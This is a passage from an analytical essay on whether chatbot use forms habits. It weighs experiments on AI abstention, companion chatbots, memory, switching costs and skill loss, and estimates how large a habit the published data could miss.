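| Weakened skill | Lower if people practised, old level if not | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Vary practice during the pause |
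| Better models | Same as for people who never paused | Depends on the new model | Unchanged | Jumps and stays there | Keep a random group on the old model |

A pause, such as Italy's four-week block, is the most useful of these events, but it must last long enough for the habit to fade. If 90% of the habit stock survived each week, about two thirds would remain after four weeks, and the habit would be hard to distinguish from knowledge.

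Weakened skill is the hardest to tell apart from habit, since both can lower use after a pause and follow a person to a new provider. What people do during the pause distinguishes them. A nurse who spends a month's pause writing her own handover notes regains her fluency, while a nurse who spends it on holiday doesn't, even though their habit stocks would shrink equally.

An upgrade is less informative about habit. Suppose a better model directly adds two conversations a week, raising use from 17.5 to 19.5. Use would stay there unless there were a habit, in which case the extra use would build up the habit stock and use would rise further to 21. But people who gradually discover what the new model can do would produce the same climb, and WildChat users' wording did become more varied when they first tried GPT-4.

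### Learning to prompt and learning what the product is worth

People can improve their prompts quickly. *Prompt Coach* (2026), an evaluation of an AI tutor for software development, found that prompt quality rose by 13.73% on average after one 60-minute lesson. Individual changes ranged from a slight decline to a gain of 38%. An AI grader set up like the study's prompt evaluator scored the prompts, so participants may partly have learned how to score well with that grader. Years of programming experience hardly predicted the quality of people's first prompts (correlation 0.11), which suggests that prompting is a separate skill.

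A lesson like this could serve as the test in the table. If a provider taught a random group of new users to prompt and their use then rose as much as it normally does over several months, learning could explain the growth without a habit. *Prompt Coach* measured only the prompts. The evidence from ordinary use is indirect. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were more likely to refine their work with it over several turns and less likely to hand over a whole task. Growing skill could explain this, but so could a difference between early and late adopters.

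The best experiment on learning what a product is worth is about search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, most of whom used Google. They asked a randomly selected group to choose a search engine and guided them through the setup, which removed most of the effort of switching. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing.

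Another group could earn money for using Bing for two weeks before making the same choice. At the usual payment of $10, 58% of Google users accepted, and 33% of those who accepted kept Bing afterwards, when they were no longer paid to. People who accept the offer probably dislike Bing less than those who decline, so it is fairer to count everyone who received it. About 19% of them kept Bing (0.58 × 0.33), still far more than 1.2%.

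Allcott and colleagues attribute this to learning. In the exit survey, 66% of the people who actively chose to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected. However, 57% said they had got used to it, which could mean that they had learned its layout or formed a habit. The choices of Bing's existing users favour learning, because they were almost the same after a trial of Google as without one. If two weeks of use were enough to form a habit, these users should have formed one for Google. If the trial works by correcting beliefs, it should matter little to them, because they already knew what Google was like.

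A third group in the experiment was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, after which they were free to change back. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Among the people who kept it, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to. This form of persistence involves neither habit nor learning, and a chatbot built into a browser or an office program could keep users in the same way.

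People's behaviour can also change a lot when the value they place on a product changes only a little. According to the study's model, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks if asked before trying it, and $2.99 if asked afterwards. Many people were close to indifferent between Google and Bing, so 21 cents was enough to change their choice. A habit study that reported only how many people changed chatbots could make the change in their preferences seem much larger than it is.

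### Memory and repeated exposure

If stored memory explains why people use a chatbot more over time, their attachment should grow faster when the chatbot remembers them. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a version of this prediction in *Tailored to you*. They randomly assigned people to three groups, and 992 finished the trial and passed at least one attention check. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In the control group, the chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. In the memory group, it received summaries of all earlier sessions. In the survey group, it had a summary of a long questionnaire participants filled in before the trial.

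Participants noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference to how close they felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, or roughly 0.6 points from the first session to the last. The extra rise in the memory group was 0.03 points per session (standard error 0.03), so the data are compatible with no effect of memory and also with an effect of 0.09 points per session, more than half the common rise.

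After the last session, the researchers measured reliance with a task in which the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither form of personalisation detectably increased the number of impossible suggestions people accepted. People in the memory group accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

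Personalisation at first made people less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. After the first session, advice uptake was 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the control group. Memory can't explain the memory group's shortfall, since there was no earlier session to remember. The researchers note that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to personalise, which may have changed their advice. Uptake then rose in every group, but faster in the survey group, which made up about half of its shortfall by the end.

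People can grow closer to a chatbot that stores nothing about them from one day to the next. This counts against stored memory as the main reason closeness grows, but it isn't evidence of a habit, because everyone followed the same schedule and nobody could choose to come back more often. The study also had no group that answered the daily questions without using a chatbot, so some of the rise in closeness may come from answering the same question five times.

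Five days may also be too short for memory to matter much. *Tailored to you* reports that memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, though it made them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. A user with two years of stored conversations has more to lose. Disclosure of personal information also grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, so memory could become more valuable as it leads users to share more. A provider could test whether memory or habit keeps long-term users coming back by switching off memory for a week for a random group of those who consent. If the cause is habit, their use should change little that week.

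### Staying with one provider

Switching costs matter most when a researcher has only one provider's records, because in those records they look like strong demand for that chatbot. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. About four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task.

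People may stay with one assistant because it suits their needs best, out of habit, or to avoid the trouble of switching. Zou, who works at the company Profound, asked users about these reasons. Claude's main users gave the highest ratings to how well it matched their needs (4.0 out of 5) and the lowest to habit (3.3), while Gemini's gave the lowest ratings to the trouble of switching (2.9). But people may not know their own reasons, and Zou leaves open how much staying depends on habit and how much on fit.

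The survey also asked each respondent to choose six times between two hypothetical assistant plans, which varied in monthly price and in how the company handled data. On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to prevent human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. These are stated values, and they measure the appeal of a plan's terms rather than the cost of leaving a provider.

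The same method could estimate switching costs in dollars if the plans also varied by provider and by whether they imported the user's history. Suppose people would pay $8 a month more to stay with their present provider, but only $3 more if a rival could import all their history. Stored history would account for $5. The remaining $3 could reflect the effort of moving, a better fit with the present product or a habit of using it.

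Whether people's attachment carries over to a new chatbot is a separate question. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai, then had 110 of them talk once a week to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. By the fourth week, 84 remained.

People's views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot. In the first week, their average ratings of the two were close on many measures, including intelligence and agency, although the new chatbot had no information about them. The gap widened on 16 of 22 measures in the second week, then narrowed from the third. Hwang and colleagues interpret the narrowing as people developing the same kind of relationship with the new chatbot that they already had with their companion.

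If past use caused this carry-over, it would suggest a habit of using companion chatbots in general, which switching providers would barely interrupt. But people who are lonely, or who tend to give high ratings, would rate both chatbots highly even if past use had no effect. A comparison group of people new to companion chatbots would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The measure closest to habit, how much people expected to miss a chatbot if they lost access, carried over only partly to the new chatbot. They expected to miss it less than their own companion, by 0.65 points on a 7-point scale in the first week and 0.64 in the fourth. Some of the attachment therefore seems specific to a particular companion, at least over four short meetings.

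### Weaker skills or less patience

Several experiments have tested what happens when people lose access to AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in total. In each, a randomly chosen group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the control group worked alone. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups tried the same three additional problems.

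| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without help: AI group, control group | Skipped: AI group, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The gaps in the top row are probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, they fixed this by using a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The AI group still solved fewer problems, but the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24).

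In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. The two groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't show that asking for answers caused the difference.

The AI group may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost skill. The control group had just worked through about a dozen more problems alone, and practice helps with fractions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, likewise found that people who never asked for AI help improved substantially. A missed gain and a lost skill affect later demand similarly, because both leave people with more reason to ask for help than they otherwise would have.

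Liu and colleagues also propose a mechanism that resembles a habit stock. When AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder and they turn to AI again. A change in how unpleasant effort feels is closer to a change in taste than to a loss of skill. Researchers could separate the two by paying people for correct answers once the AI is taken away. Payment should restore the performance of people who had become less willing to try, but it can't restore a skill they no longer have. In these experiments, pay didn't depend on the answers. The test also followed within minutes, so the effect may have vanished by the next day.

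The direction of the effect on skill isn't settled either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments with opposite results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Barcaui found that students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. If a chatbot teaches people to manage without it, they could use it less later, which could hide a habit in the data.

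None of these experiments measured whether people who had become worse at working alone then asked for more help. The logic puzzle experiment has most of the design needed to test this. It randomly varied the cost of asking for help, and people in the low-cost group asked more often, an average of 6.67 times. Adding a final round with the same cost for everyone would show whether that group kept asking more often. If it did, the group's unaided scores could indicate how much of the difference came from weaker skill.

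### One exposure or many

A habit stock grows with every use, but one use may be enough to discover that a product is good or to get past the trouble of setting it up. In *Incentives and Habit Formation in Health Screenings*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024) compared these possibilities in an experiment with 4,799 employees of the University of Illinois. They use "habit formation" for any causal effect of past behaviour on present behaviour, which is called state dependence in earlier sections.

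The university offered 3,275 of the employees a free health screening in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Each year, a new random draw decided who would also receive money for attending, from $75 to $200 depending on the year and the draw. The 2016 payments raised attendance that year from 49.4% to 61.8%, or 12.4 percentage points. They also raised attendance in 2017 by 4.5 points, even though the 2017 draw was independent of the 2016 one. Dividing 4.5 by 12.4 gives the effect of the screening itself, which is that attending in 2016 made a person 36 points more likely to attend in 2017. The effect on attendance in 2018 was almost as large, at 33 points.

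Attending the 2017 screening raised attendance in 2018 by only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Among the other 1,524 employees, whom the university first invited in 2017, it raised attendance in 2018 by 32 points, so the 2017 screening itself does not explain the small effect in the first group.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with a habit stock. In the habit stock equation, a screening one year ago adds ρ to today's stock and a screening two years ago adds ρ². Because ρ must be below 1, the more recent screening should matter more. Here the older one mattered about five times as much, which would require a ρ of about 5. Jones and colleagues conclude that the results rule out addiction and fit learning or the discovery of a taste.

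But the estimate for the second screening is imprecise. Judging by the group sizes, its standard error is roughly 8 points, so a true effect of 20 points would still fit the data. Jones and colleagues could reject equal effects of the first and second screenings only at the 10% level. Also, about two in five employees had skipped the 2016 screening, so some of the people who came for the money in 2017 were attending for the first time. If only the first exposure matters, and the money persuaded first-time and repeat attenders equally, the average effect should have been about 14 points rather than zero, and the estimate of 6 is compatible with both.

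A later version of the study, *How Do Habits Form?* (2024), distinguishes early, late and repeated screening and reaches the same conclusion. It adds that estimates without the random payments suggest instead that the habit grows with repetition. Lasting differences between people probably explain this, and they could mislead an analyst of chatbot logs in the same way.

A one-exposure effect could badly distort a habit-stock estimate for chatbots. Suppose that each week 10% of the people who have not yet discovered a chatbot do so, and that everyone who has discovered it has 17.5 conversations a week. A regression of this week's use on last week's would then give a coefficient of 0.9. If people who had discovered the chatbot had ten fewer conversations one week, their use in later weeks would not change, because they would not forget what they had discovered. But a researcher who took the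 coefficient as the effect of a habit would predict nine fewer conversations the next week and 90 fewer over all later weeks combined.

Experiments could also mislead, because the same people would produce different estimates as newcomers than as experienced users. Paying experienced users to stay away for a month would have no after-effect, so the researcher would conclude that past use does not matter. Paying newcomers to try the chatbot would have an effect that never faded, so the researcher would estimate ρ(1 + k) at 1, the value at which a habit no longer fades.

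Real users may discover uses for a chatbot one at a time, such as writing emails, finding recipes and handling a dispute with a landlord. Their use would climb gradually, as it does when a habit stock grows, but it would not fall after a pause.

The health screenings don't show that chatbots work this way, because a fast-fading habit would almost disappear in the year between appointments. In the social media experiment, participants already knew the apps well, so discovering the product can't explain the after-effect. The after-effect also faded from 19 to 12 minutes, which would not have happened if it came from a lasting discovery that life is fine with less social media.

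The repeated draws would work for chatbots if researchers shortened the interval from a year to a month. They could pay a random half of a group of newcomers to use a chatbot in the first month, draw a new random half for the second, and measure everyone's use in the third. With a habit stock, use in the second month should affect third-month use more than use in the first month does. If one exposure is enough, use in the second month should affect only people who had not used the chatbot in the first.

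## Does chatbot use stay changed after an experiment ends?

No published experiment appears to have paid newcomers to use a chatbot in randomly chosen months. But several have temporarily changed people's use and then looked at what they did afterwards, which is close to the test a habit model needs. In the most informative experiment with established users, by Zhao and colleagues, people gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

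### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues recruited Americans whose main assistant was ChatGPT, who had used it at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month, and who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to abstain for fourteen days and a control group of 319 to abstain for one day. The control group abstained for a day so that fewer people would drop out or guess what answers the researchers wanted.

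A browser extension blocked 36 AI assistant web addresses. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which covers all their devices, so it could detect phone use of ChatGPT but not of Gemini. In the fourteen-day group, 81% of those who completed the final survey had fully complied.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group during the abstention, and was 0.16 lower two weeks after it ended. It fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among people who used AI more each day. A fast-fading habit stock should produce the opposite pattern, because it depends on recent use and hardly at all on use a year ago. However, people with older accounts may differ in other ways, and a change in loneliness does not show a change in demand for a chatbot.

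Two weeks after the abstention, 442 people answered questions about their current AI use. Of these, 326 also shared their ChatGPT usage records, which don't match the answers.

In the survey, people in the fourteen-day group reported spending 0.434 standard deviations less time with AI than the control group (p < 0.001). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the fourteen-day group would be at about the 33rd percentile of the control group. The fourteen-day group also reported using AI less intensively, by 0.276 standard deviations. In the records, they had slightly fewer messages and sessions and spent slightly less time on ChatGPT, but none of these differences was close to significant (p-values from 0.69 to 0.86).

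The records also show that people in the fourteen-day group spent an average of 68 minutes less on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the experiment than in the two weeks before it. A control group is needed to tell whether their habit weakened, because their use might have fallen anyway. Most of the follow-up took place in late June and early July, when students have few essays to write, and people who qualify for a study because they use ChatGPT a lot may use it less later.

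### Why the answers and the records might disagree

The survey asked about AI in general, while the records cover only ChatGPT, so people could have cut back only on other assistants. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the two, because ChatGPT was everyone's main assistant. Someone who spends 80% of their AI time on ChatGPT would reduce that time by only 20% if they gave up every other assistant.

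About a quarter of the people who answered the follow-up survey did not share their records. If the people who cut back most were the least willing to share, the records would not show their reduction. Researchers could check this by comparing the survey answers of only the 326 people who shared their records.

Unequal dropout is a bigger concern. In the fourteen-day group, 85.9% completed the survey at the end of the abstention, compared with 74.3% of the control group, perhaps because the fourteen-day group had an $80 bonus to collect and the control group only $5.71. Two weeks later, 76% of the original fourteen-day group and 66% of the original control group answered. Matching the control group's response rate would require removing about 14% of the fourteen-day group's respondents. In the worst case, removing those who reported the least AI use would shrink the difference from 0.43 to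 about 0.18 standard deviations, assuming again that the answers follow a bell curve. Dropout could therefore explain more than half of the reported reduction, but probably not all of it.

The same calculation also weakens the evidence from the records. In the fourteen-day group, 56% of people shared their records, compared with 48% of the control group. If the additional people who shared were the group's heaviest users, including them could hide a real reduction in chatbot use of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

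People may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They had just earned $80 for staying away from AI, and the same researchers were now asking how much they used it. Someone who had gone two weeks without AI might also sincerely think of themselves as a lighter user. Both errors are easy to make because the total time spent on many short conversations is hard to estimate. People answer simpler questions more accurately. Liu and colleagues checked the answers of 37 people who said they had not used the AI during a single session, and about 84% had sent it no messages.

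The records are therefore the better evidence on ChatGPT use. Zhao and colleagues describe what lasted as a change in how participants perceive their AI use.

### How large a habit could the records miss?

A habit model predicts how much less people will use ChatGPT after a two-week break. In the earlier example, a user with ρ = 0.3 and k = 1 normally has 17.5 conversations a week. Two weeks without ChatGPT would reduce the user's habit stock from 7.5 to about 0.7. The user would then have 10.7 conversations in the first week back and 13.4 in the second, which is 31% fewer than usual over the two weeks.

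The social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests a similar figure. About a third of the reduction in use remained in the three weeks after the payments ended. If the same share remained after a complete break from ChatGPT, people would use it about a third less than usual.

Whether 326 people are enough to detect such a reduction depends on how much use varies between people. With 172 people in one group and 154 in the other, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is

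2.8 × √(1/172 + 1/154) ≈ 0.31 standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual threshold of significance, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

If weekly use has a standard deviation of 20 conversations, as in an earlier example, 0.31 standard deviations is 6.2 conversations, or 35% of average use. The study would then be slightly too small to reliably detect a habit like the one in that example. If use before and after the experiment had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for each person's earlier use would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 0.22 standard deviations, or 25% of average use.

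A null result rules out a habit of this size only if the confidence interval excludes it. Zhao and colleagues report coefficients and p-values for the records, from which one can calculate approximate intervals. They analysed the logarithms of the usage measures, and the coefficients are probably in log units rather than standard deviations. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.09 for sessions, 0.20 for messages and 0.45 for time, which would be much closer together if all three measures were in standard deviations. Assuming log units, the results convert to percentages as follows.

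| Measure | Difference from control group | 95% interval | Smallest reliably detectable reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4% fewer | 20% fewer to 16% more | 23% |
| Messages | 4% fewer | 34% fewer to 42% more | 42% |
| Time | 11% less | 63% less to 116% more | 72% |

A reduction of a third is well outside the interval for sessions, just inside the one for messages, and well inside the one for time. Sessions are the closest match to the conversations in the example, so the records are some evidence against a habit as strong as the one for social media, but they are compatible with a weaker habit that reduces sessions by 10 or 15%.

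The interval for sessions may be wrong, however. The p-value for sessions is 0.686 before correction for multiple tests and 0.451 after. Such a correction can't lower a p-value, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

Extra use by people catching up on postponed tasks could also have hidden the effect of a weakened habit. Weekly figures would help to separate the two effects, because catching up should raise use mostly in the first week, when a weakened habit should lower it most.

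The results also depend on who agrees to take part. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 2,895 were willing to stop for $40 a week. People with a strong habit, or a job that depends on ChatGPT, would be more likely to refuse. Even a precise estimate of zero habit formation among those who accepted wouldn't show whether the others have a habit.

### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

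Experiments can also start a habit instead of interrupting one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing the New York Times word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. They predicted that the chatbot would not be more habit-forming than the games.

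Four weeks after the experiment ended, they asked participants whether they had carried on, and for how long. In each group, 65 people answered.

| Continued use after the 21 days | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 25 |
| A few days | 5 | 5 |
| 1–2 weeks | 3 | 6 |
| 3–4 weeks | 0 | 3 |
| Still using it | 6 | 26 |

Four weeks later, 9% of the Replika group were still using it, while 40% of the word game group were still playing. The Replika group was also less likely to have continued at all (22%, compared with 62% of the word game group). Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

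Fewer people kept using Replika than the word games, but this does not show that using Replika has no effect on later use. Testing that would require a comparison with similar people who had not used Replika in the experiment. Probably very few of them would have started using it in any given month, so even the six people who were still using it may be evidence that past use matters. Those six may have formed a habit, or may simply have discovered a product they liked.

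The word games are also a demanding comparison. Wordle encourages people to return by offering one new puzzle a day and counting how many days in a row they have solved it. Some participants may also have played it before the experiment and would have continued anyway.

Guingrich and Graziano assigned participants their activity and paid them a weekly bonus of up to $10 for taking part every day. People in both groups took part on about 6.6 days a week. In the habit stock equation, a conversation adds to the stock whether or not someone is paid for it. But people may find a conversation less rewarding if they are having it to earn a bonus, which may weaken reinforcement.

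People who choose a companion chatbot themselves seem much more likely to keep using chatbots. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey in *Living with AI Companions*, 331 were still using chatbots about a year after the first survey. But only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey, and those who had lost interest in chatbots may have been less likely to answer. Lasting differences between people could also explain why some kept using them.

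Novelty could have affected the Replika result in either direction. Some people may have enjoyed the chatbot only because it was new, and lost interest before the three weeks ended. Guingrich and Graziano cite an earlier experiment in which people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks and felt less drawn to it as time went on. Others may have needed more than three weeks of ten-minute conversations to form an attachment.

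The result also depends on how good Replika was at the time. People will form little of a habit with a chatbot that gives dull or repetitive answers, however often they use it, so the result may not apply to better companion chatbots. As a precaution, Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which ruled out many of the conversations people might come back for.

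The follow-up relied on what participants said. Whether they continued is easier to remember than how many minutes they spent, so their answers are probably more accurate than the reports of time spent in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Some people might still have been embarrassed to admit talking to a companion chatbot, while few would hide playing Wordle. But closing the gap would take a lot of underreporting, since 26 more people in the Replika group would have had to continue without saying so.

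A Canadian experiment had a similar outcome with a different chatbot. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Afterwards, the students who had texted another student were the most likely to continue their activity, followed by the chatbot group and then the journal group. As with Replika, the comparison is between activities, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having used a chatbot.

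### A single exposure

The clearest sign that using a chatbot can raise later use comes from an early ChatGPT experiment. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks and introduced a randomly chosen group to ChatGPT. Two weeks after the experiment, that group was twice as likely as the others to use ChatGPT in their jobs, and two months after it, they were 1.6 times as likely.

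The ratio of the two groups' rates could have fallen from 2 to 1.6 without the effect fading. Suppose 15% of the control group used ChatGPT at work after two weeks and 25% after two months, because it was becoming popular everywhere. The treatment group's rates would then be 30% and 40%, which is 15 percentage points higher both times.

A habit stock probably doesn't explain why one short session had such a lasting effect. With the parameter values from the social media experiment, most of the effect would have disappeared after two months. People more likely learned that ChatGPT existed and was useful for their work. The same experiment would probably have a much smaller effect now that most professionals have tried a chatbot.

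*Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot for a single medical visit, after which the link expired. Three to six months later, these patients visited doctors about as often as other patients, but an effect on medical testing at their visits remained. The paper suggests that the one exposure may have changed what patients wanted and asked for, or that patients may have kept consulting other AI tools. Only the second explanation involves demand for chatbots, and asking patients about their later AI use would help distinguish the two.

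### Trials that stopped too early or measured something else

Most experiments that give people a chatbot don't track their use of it after the experiment ends. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked randomly chosen French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, and found that this made them lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. Their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), includes only two surveys, one before the 28 days and one at the end. It also includes a question about how many euros people would need to give up generative AI for a week. Comparing the two groups' answers at the end would show whether a month of daily conversations raised the value people place on AI, although the question is hypothetical.

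Several other experiments took AI away and then tested how well people worked without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the gains from AI carried over to a follow-up task and that earlier AI use did no detectable harm. People had no assistant in the final test, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), so the test couldn't show whether they wanted an assistant more than before.

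Everyone in Italy regained access to ChatGPT when the country's block ended, but the available evidence again concerns work. According to *Beyond Code*, Italian developers shared knowledge 9.6% more after the block than before it, relative to developers elsewhere. The researchers think ChatGPT freed up time for this. The developers may have returned immediately to their old level of ChatGPT use, but their work activity doesn't show whether they did.

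Companies usually end workplace trials by giving the tool to everyone instead of taking it away. Alibaba did this in the trial that *Generative AI in Action* describes. In early 2024, it gave 2,895 customer service agents access to suggested replies for four weeks while 3,045 went without, and the day after the trial ended it gave the tool to all of them. In *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, Bloom and Moore (2026) are studying a large technology company that followed the same sequence with its sales and support staff.

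Such a rollout can still test whether past use matters. From the day it starts, both groups have the same tool and differ on average only in their experience of it. In the example with k = 1, a newcomer would begin at 10 uses a week and someone with an established habit at 17.5. If Alibaba's experienced agents used the suggestions no more than the newcomers did in their first days, past use would seem to have little effect in that job. If the experienced agents used them more, the result would be harder to interpret, because they would also have had four weeks to learn when the suggestions were worth using.

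The comparison works best if the control group has not been using something similar. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), researchers randomly gave workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, but workers in both groups could already use ChatGPT. If people form a habit for AI assistants in general, some workers in the control group would have had the habit before they opened Copilot, and the difference between the groups would understate the effect of past use.
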